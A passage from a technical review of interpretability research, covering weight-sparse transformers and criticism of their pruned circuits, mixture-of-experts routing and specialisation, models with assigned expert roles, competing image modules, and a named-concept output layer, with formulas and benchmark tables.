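If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. For example, 20,000 connections average 20 per neuron across 1,000 neurons but only 10 across 2,000, so there is less to explain about each neuron. The wider model is also more expressive because there are many more possible positions for those connections.

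Larger models can therefore be easier to understand, at least when smaller circuits count as easier to understand and the number of connections does not grow with the model. Training these sparse models for longer, however, lowered their loss but generally made their circuits larger.

The extra computing needed to train sparse models is a poor measure of how much a network gains from having more connections, because much of that computing is due to the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, so the chip either wastes time multiplying by zero or uses the slower circuits. Training is also inefficient because many neurons stop activating. Gao and colleagues expect to improve the training method, but think irregularly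 sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The smallest model in which Han and colleagues found specialised neurons has 24 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but not at the frontier. They also warn that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

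### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of the three tasks: choosing a pronoun to match a name, and a simplified names task. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by less.

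Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the correct word more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Finding a small circuit that does a task is therefore weak evidence that the model does the task that way.

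Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the model they came from. In the simplified names task, the model reads "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and should continue with "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the successful circuits used that shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81 per cent of the same-gender prompts right, so it was not using the shortcut.

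One cause is a rescaling step in transformers. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, and the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, so a few weak signals can have the same effect as many. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's value, the circuits became much larger but did not reliably behave more like the model. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. He concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not claim that sparse training fails. The evidence for the quotation and bracket circuits is stronger than for the average circuit, because Gao and colleagues checked them by hand and tested the bracket prediction on the full model.

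Another weakness of the 16-fold difference is that counting edges automatically favours sparse models. Two groups of ten neurons have 100 edges between them when fully connected, but only ten when nine in ten weights are removed. Drori counted nodes instead and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models, so edge counting cannot explain the whole difference.

It does seem to explain the result in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from an already trained image transformer, and the wiring became more modular. The circuits for recognising particular classes of image contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but no fewer nodes. When circuits were matched for how accurately they reproduced their model's decisions, those in the dense model contained 15 per cent of all nodes, and those in the pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage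 points more. The pruned circuits for different classes also overlapped no less than the dense ones. Zhang limited the rescaling, and found that without this limit the pruned circuits looked misleadingly small.

Removing connections from a trained model may therefore do little to reorganise its computation, while training with few connections may do more. But Gao and colleagues also removed a far larger share of the weights and studied code instead of images. Applying Zhang's controls to models trained with few connections from the start would help separate these explanations.

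Dense models may also have more compact circuits than the comparison implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in an ordinary model. In the paper's tests, circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features.

### Explaining one weight at a time

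Circuits depend on the task that researchers choose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this dependence by studying where a single weight matters across the training text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. One weight mattered mainly at the words "import" and "from".

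To score a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied. If $L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss with the weight off everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss after this restoration, the share of the effect that the rule recovers is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_f}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

Suppose switching the weight off raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, which recovers 90 per cent of the increase. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover very little. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

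| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures cover only nonzero weights in MLP blocks. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. The sparse one had about six times as many reliably explained weights. The exact rates depend on which language model writes the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order with every rule-writing model tested.

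Most nonzero weights remained unexplained even in the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of all weights have an explanation if zeros count, but this is a generous measure. If 99 per cent of a model's weights are zero and 15 per cent of the others pass the test, over 99 per cent count as explained, yet the unexplained weights may still account for most of the model's computation. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Nearly all of them refer to one token or its close neighbours, so the test would miss a weight whose role depends on the meaning of a sentence.

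Limiting the number of active neurons can also make a model easier to understand, without removing connections. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. A language model described each of 100 neurons from examples, then used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active on new text. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, 67 per cent for a dense model of the same width, and the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

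According to the fitted formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight raises the loss by only about 3 per cent, and making the block 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. In a dense block trained to imitate a sparse one, each neuron combined about 150 of the sparse block's neurons.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Sparse models would be more useful if they could explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges, which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one before every attention and MLP block. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation could start in one model and switch to the other through a bridge, while still giving nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

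A bridge can carry an edit from the sparse model to the dense one. If a sparse channel has activation $a$ and the researchers want it to be $a'$, they change the dense model's activations by

$$\Delta h = s\,(a' - a)\,d$$

where $d$ is the dense direction that the bridge assigns to that channel and $s$ sets the strength, from 0 to 1. In one test, they edited the channel for the type of quotation mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. In another, they edited a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, and the dense model became somewhat more likely to predict a colon.

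These edits show that the directions found through the bridge affect the dense model's answers, but not that the dense model reaches those answers through the same small circuit. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models do poorly on largely the same tokens, but this shows only that the models behave similarly. Gao and colleagues call the bridge results preliminary. One proposal is to build bridges only for a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining the whole model.

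Another approach rewrites the dense model's own weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can ablate it like a neuron. After replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, they trained the nonzero values on a little more text. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained sparse from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used less than 1 per cent as much text as training from scratch, not counting GPT-2's original training text.

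On two of four tasks, the circuit found in the model trained from scratch was not necessary, because removing it barely hurt performance or even improved it. The rewritten model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks. This only mildly challenges Gao and colleagues' work, because the model trained from scratch kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on active neurons.

The clearest evidence that ordinarily trained models could be simplified with little increase in loss comes from attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two existing models with a penalty on the number of links between tokens. The weights stayed dense. Their method strengthened the penalty while the loss stayed near a target and eased it when the loss rose too far. In OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters), only 0.44 per cent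 of the links remained active, with a target loss of 2.29, compared with the original model's loss of 2.25. In GPT-2, the number of attention heads needed to explain most of the model's behaviour on one copying task fell from 61 to 9.

Most of the removed attention links had contributed almost nothing to prediction, and nothing in the original training had favored dropping them. The small loss in performance was shown only for attention, because the MLP blocks remained dense. The experiment also did not test whether the MLP neurons became any easier to understand.

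## Models built from experts or named concepts

When developers remove connections from a network, its parts still form wherever training happens to produce them. Developers can instead build the parts in from the start, as separate sub-networks or a list of named concepts. They usually report that such models perform about as well as ordinary ones, but the models have drawbacks that benchmark scores don't fully measure.

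### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts replaces each MLP block of a transformer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router scores every expert using the token's current vector $x$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The $k$ experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and their outputs $E_i(x)$ are added up:

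$$\text{output} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top } k} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

Developers adopted this design for efficiency, because the computation for each token depends on how many experts process it, not on how many exist. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard mixture with 14 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion of them for each token. After 130 billion tokens of training, it scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects. A dense model that also used 1 billion parameters per token scored 33.0 per cent. The mixture still needs more memory than the dense model, because a computer running it normally has to hold all 14 billion parameters.

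A router can easily fall into sending most tokens to a few favourite experts, so developers add a load-balancing penalty:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability assigned to that expert. If each token went to one of 128 experts, the penalty would be 1 when the tokens were spread evenly and 128 when one expert received them all. The penalty is a structural pressure towards using the experts evenly, but it does not favour dividing the work by subject.

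### Why experts rarely match subjects

Researchers who examined Mixtral, an early open mixture of experts, found that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated their analysis on a newer model and again found that most experts received text from different sources in roughly the usual proportions. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in their standard mixture of experts, and the groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

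One reason is that the router makes a new choice for every token in every layer, and a word like "the" is used in much the same way in a biology paper as in a court ruling. Load balancing can also work against subject experts, because developers often calculate its penalty over only a few documents at a time, and a biology paper that used only biology experts would raise it. According to *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), earlier experiments found that making one routing choice for a whole passage produces experts in particular domains, while routing each token separately often produces experts in shallow syntax.

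Context still has some influence on ordinary routers. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), for example, the word "bank" went to mostly different experts in a phrase about a river and a phrase about a central bank. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the most important neurons for different kinds of text. In one model, the overlap between domains rose from 24 to 48 per cent when the comparison used only tokens found in every domain. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the difference between domains, but the most important neurons for the same tokens still differed from one domain to another.

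Experts could also be specialised in ways that a comparison of broad subjects would miss. *RouterInterp* suggests that each expert may cover several unrelated narrow topics, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated features. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts with narrow tasks, such as handling legal citations or continuing a sentence after "and" or "or". People could understand such an expert even though it doesn't correspond to a subject.

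Removing experts, or ablation, is a stricter test of whether they form modules. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. Before removing any experts, they chose the 16 most associated with each of six kinds of text: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They counted a group as a module if removing it damaged performance on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged performance on any related kind at most a third as much as on its own.

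Only the Arabic experts clearly passed. Removing them reduced the model's typical probability for the correct Arabic token from about 12 to 2 per cent, with much less damage to English. The Spanish experts were borderline because removing them also harmed Arabic. Removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics questions and 11 on general ones, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. The Arabic result agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary models have separate neurons for Chinese but not for biology, since Arabic also has its own script. However, these results come from one model, and Salomone and colleagues do not claim that other mixtures would give the same count.

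### One pool of experts per document

EMO is a mixture of experts that Wang and colleagues designed to specialise by subject without subject labels. They reasoned that the tokens of one document usually share a subject, so they made them share a pool of experts. During training, the router's probabilities are averaged over the document's $T$ tokens, and the $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool:

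$$\text{pool} = \text{top } d \text{ of } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Each token then uses the best eight experts in the pool, plus one that processes every token. The researchers varied $d$ at random between documents so the model would work with pools of many sizes. They also calculated the load-balancing penalty over many more documents at once, which let each document use few experts while the whole collection used them all.

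The resulting groups of tokens had subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, according to descriptions written by a language model. Small groups of experts were also useful on their own. For each subject in MMLU, the researchers kept the most relevant quarter of the experts and deleted the rest. EMO's average score fell by about 1 point, compared with more than 10 for the standard mixture. With only an eighth of the experts, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard mixture about 15. Random subsets soon did no better than guessing, so the choice of experts mattered.

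These averages exclude MMLU's "other" category, which mixes subjects. In a version of EMO trained on less text, small subsets of experts did worse on that category than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as further evidence that EMO keeps different abilities in different experts. Keeping only a subset of experts is a weaker test than a double dissociation, because the experts needed for mathematics might also be important for history.

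The full EMO model scored slightly lower than a standard mixture-of-experts model on four of Wang and colleagues' five sets of tests, though they say that it matches the standard model.

| Tests | Standard, 130 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 60.1 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 51.0 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
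| MMLU | 37.5 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 15.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.2 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Each of EMO's four shortfalls is about what the standard model would lose by training on a third less text. This rough estimate comes from the first two columns of scores and assumes that scores rise by the same amount each time the training text doubles, though it relies on only two lengths of training. EMO did slightly better on MMLU, but it trailed on the same four sets of tests after 130 billion tokens too, so the shortfalls are less likely to be due to chance.

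Developers may not need to impose the pools from the start. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule only during the last 50 billion tokens of a standard model's training, keeping a quarter of the experts lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points. That drop is larger than EMO's but much smaller than the drop for the standard model without the rule.

### Experts with assigned roles

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, chose the experts' subjects themselves. They copied every layer of an existing language model four times and assigned the copies to language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, a division modeled on four networks in the human brain. A router sends each token to one copy. Unlike most experts, each copy has its own attention heads as well as an MLP block.

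Training had three stages. First, the researchers had GPT-4o assign each sentence in 3,055 worked examples to one of the four roles, and they trained each expert on the sentences for its role. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without role labels. The experts kept their roles while the model was trained for performance in this last stage, although the loss had no term to preserve those roles.

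Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert improved it slightly. The experts' effects on social reasoning are less certain because none of the four main benchmarks mainly tests it. Removing the language expert harmed performance on nearly everything, as expected, because it processes most text in the early layers.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their model with a dense one and with a four-expert model that had no assigned roles, using the same training data. These are the average scores on the four benchmarks:

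| Starting model | Dense | Experts without roles | Experts with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 25.4 | 22.2 | 25.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 41.3 | 37.8 | 39.4 |

Assigning roles recovered much of the performance lost by splitting the model. But at the larger size, the dense model did better on all four benchmarks, even though the modular one stored about four times as many parameters in its layers. Two sizes are too few to establish that the gap grows with model size.

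A version with shared attention, as in most mixtures of experts, specialised at 1 billion parameters but not at 3 billion. The version with separate attention specialised at both sizes. The researchers tested no larger models. A method that produces modules in a small model may therefore need a different architecture in a larger one.

### Modules that compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, used neither role labels nor a separate router. They divided a layer of 512 neurons in a small image classifier into four modules. For each image, the module with the strongest total activation stays on and the others are set to zero. The loss includes an extra term:

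$$L_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q_i) - H(\bar q)$$

Here $q_i$ contains image $i$'s probabilities for the four modules, $\bar q$ is the average of $q_i$ over a batch of $B$ images, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly probability is spread. If every image has equal probabilities for all four modules, $H(q_i)$ and $H(\bar q)$ are both $\ln 4$ and the term is 0. The term is also 0 if every image has all its probability on the same module, because both entropies are then zero. It reaches its lowest value, $-\ln 4$ or about −1.39, when each image has all its probability on one module and the batch is divided equally among the four.

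On 100 classes of photograph, the network with competing modules was 57.8 per cent accurate, compared with 58.8 per cent for an ordinary network. A second measure, which runs from 0 to 1.39 for four modules, shows how strongly the module an image uses depends on its class. The score was 0.65 for the competing modules and 0.04 for equal blocks of neurons in the ordinary network. A network trained to keep its connections within groups scored only 0.05, another case in which modular wiring did not produce specialised functions.

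Ablation supports the result in only one of the two layers tested. The researchers assigned each class to the module it used most, removed one module at a time, and compared the damage to that module's classes with the damage to the rest. In the later layer, the difference was 18 percentage points for competing modules and 7 for the ordinary network. In the earlier layer, it was 11 points for both. Judging specialisation by which module an image uses can therefore overstate it.

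The effect on accuracy depended on where the modules were. In single runs, putting them in the first of the three layers after the image filters cut accuracy from 58.8 to 57.2 per cent, while using either of the next two improved it slightly. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that early features are too general to divide between modules without losing useful shared computation. The method also worked in a larger convolutional network and a small vision transformer, with accuracy within a percentage point of the ordinary versions, but the researchers never divided more than three layers.

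### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, supplies concepts instead of modules. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, its researchers compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and had a separate model label passages of the training text with them. They then inserted a concept layer between the last transformer layer and the output head, which scores possible tokens. The concept layer divides the final activations $h$ into three parts:

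$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The named part $\hat k$ is a sum of learned directions, one for each concept in the library, weighted by how strongly the model detects that concept. The part $\hat u$ does the same for a much larger set of concepts that the model learns without names, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output head only multiplies and adds, so the score of a token $y$ divides in the same way:

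$$\ell_y = \hat k\cdot W_y + \hat u\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the output head's list of weights for that token. A person can therefore read off how much each named concept raised or lowered the score. Adding a concept's direction to the activations also steers the text towards that concept.

The researchers train the model to predict text and also train the layer to detect the labelled concepts, leave little in the residual, and keep the named and unnamed parts from duplicating each other. They sometimes drop the residual during training so that the model cannot rely on it too much.

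They trained next-token and masked-token models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer shifts the exponents of the compute-optimal scaling laws by a small, fixed amount, and conclude that its performance penalty does not grow with scale. That follows if the exponents only describe how to divide computing power between model size and data. If they describe the loss itself, the penalty grows with scale even when the shift is fixed. Lowering the exponent by 0.001 makes the reducible loss another 0.7 per cent higher, relative to a model without the layer, with each thousandfold increase in computing power.

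Four interpretability metrics also improved with computing power. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) fits each metric $m$ to the number of parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$:

$$m(P,D) = e \pm \big(A_P P^{-\alpha} + A_D D^{-\beta}\big)$$

Here $e$ is the value that the metric approaches with scale, and the other constants determine how quickly it gets there. These fits explained 62 to 94 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 49 to 75 per cent for fits that used only total computing power. Concept detection and the separation of named from unnamed concepts depended mostly on model size, while the match between the concepts' directions and their names depended mostly on the amount of data.

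The researchers then trained Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters, on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Trends fitted to the smaller models predicted its loss to within 0.11, an error of about 10 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. Three of the interpretability metrics were close to the predictions, and named and unnamed concepts were better separated than predicted. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differed in data and design, so comparing the smaller models trained with and without the layer is a better way to judge how the layer affects performance.

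### What the concept metrics measure

Three of the four metrics closely match things the models were trained to do: detect the labelled concepts, keep the named and unnamed parts separate, and leave little in the residual. Larger models usually get better at tasks they are trained on, so improvement on these metrics is evidence that the training works at larger scales. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the network becomes easier to understand. Guide Labs says the metrics test "necessary properties of the specific interface" that the architecture was trained to provide, which is a narrower claim than saying the whole model is interpretable.

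The division into three parts would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual makes up any difference. The metric for how much of a prediction comes from concepts includes the unnamed ones, so it can overstate how much the named concepts contribute. If the named concepts add 1 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts add 8 and the residual adds 1, the metric is 90 per cent, but the named concepts contribute only 10 per cent.

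The remaining metric is more informative because training doesn't directly reward it. A language model is given the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they match the concept's name. For example, a direction for publishing should promote words related to publishing. Improvement on this metric suggests that the named directions acquire appropriate meanings, although it tests their effect on individual tokens and not on whole arguments.

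Steering provides causal evidence that the directions influence what the model writes. But the concept layer comes after all the ordinary transformer layers, so it explains only the final step, from supervised concepts to tokens. If the model detects "fraud" in a contract, a person can see that this concept made certain words more likely, but not how the model reached that judgement or whether it was sound. Researchers could test whether the supervision also reorganises the earlier layers by looking for circuits in matched models with and without the concept layer.

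### Whether the structure is free

At the scales tested, models with these kinds of structure score nearly as well as models without it, but the structure has drawbacks. EMO's shortfall is small in points but may be as large as the gain from a third of its training text. The model with assigned roles needs far more memory than the dense one, and Guide Labs had to label about 11 billion passages. Average scores can also hide losses on rare tasks, where larger models make many of their gains. Apart from Command A+, which was tested but not designed to be modular, the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters.

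These designs may also lose little performance because they label large blocks of computation and constrain little of what happens inside them. EMO restricts which experts a document can use but not what those experts compute, the image modules reduced performance least in late layers, and the concept layer comes after almost all the computation. The weight-sparse transformers in the previous section impose structure on every connection so that people can follow the computation step by step, and they needed far more computing power than dense models, though partly because of hardware.
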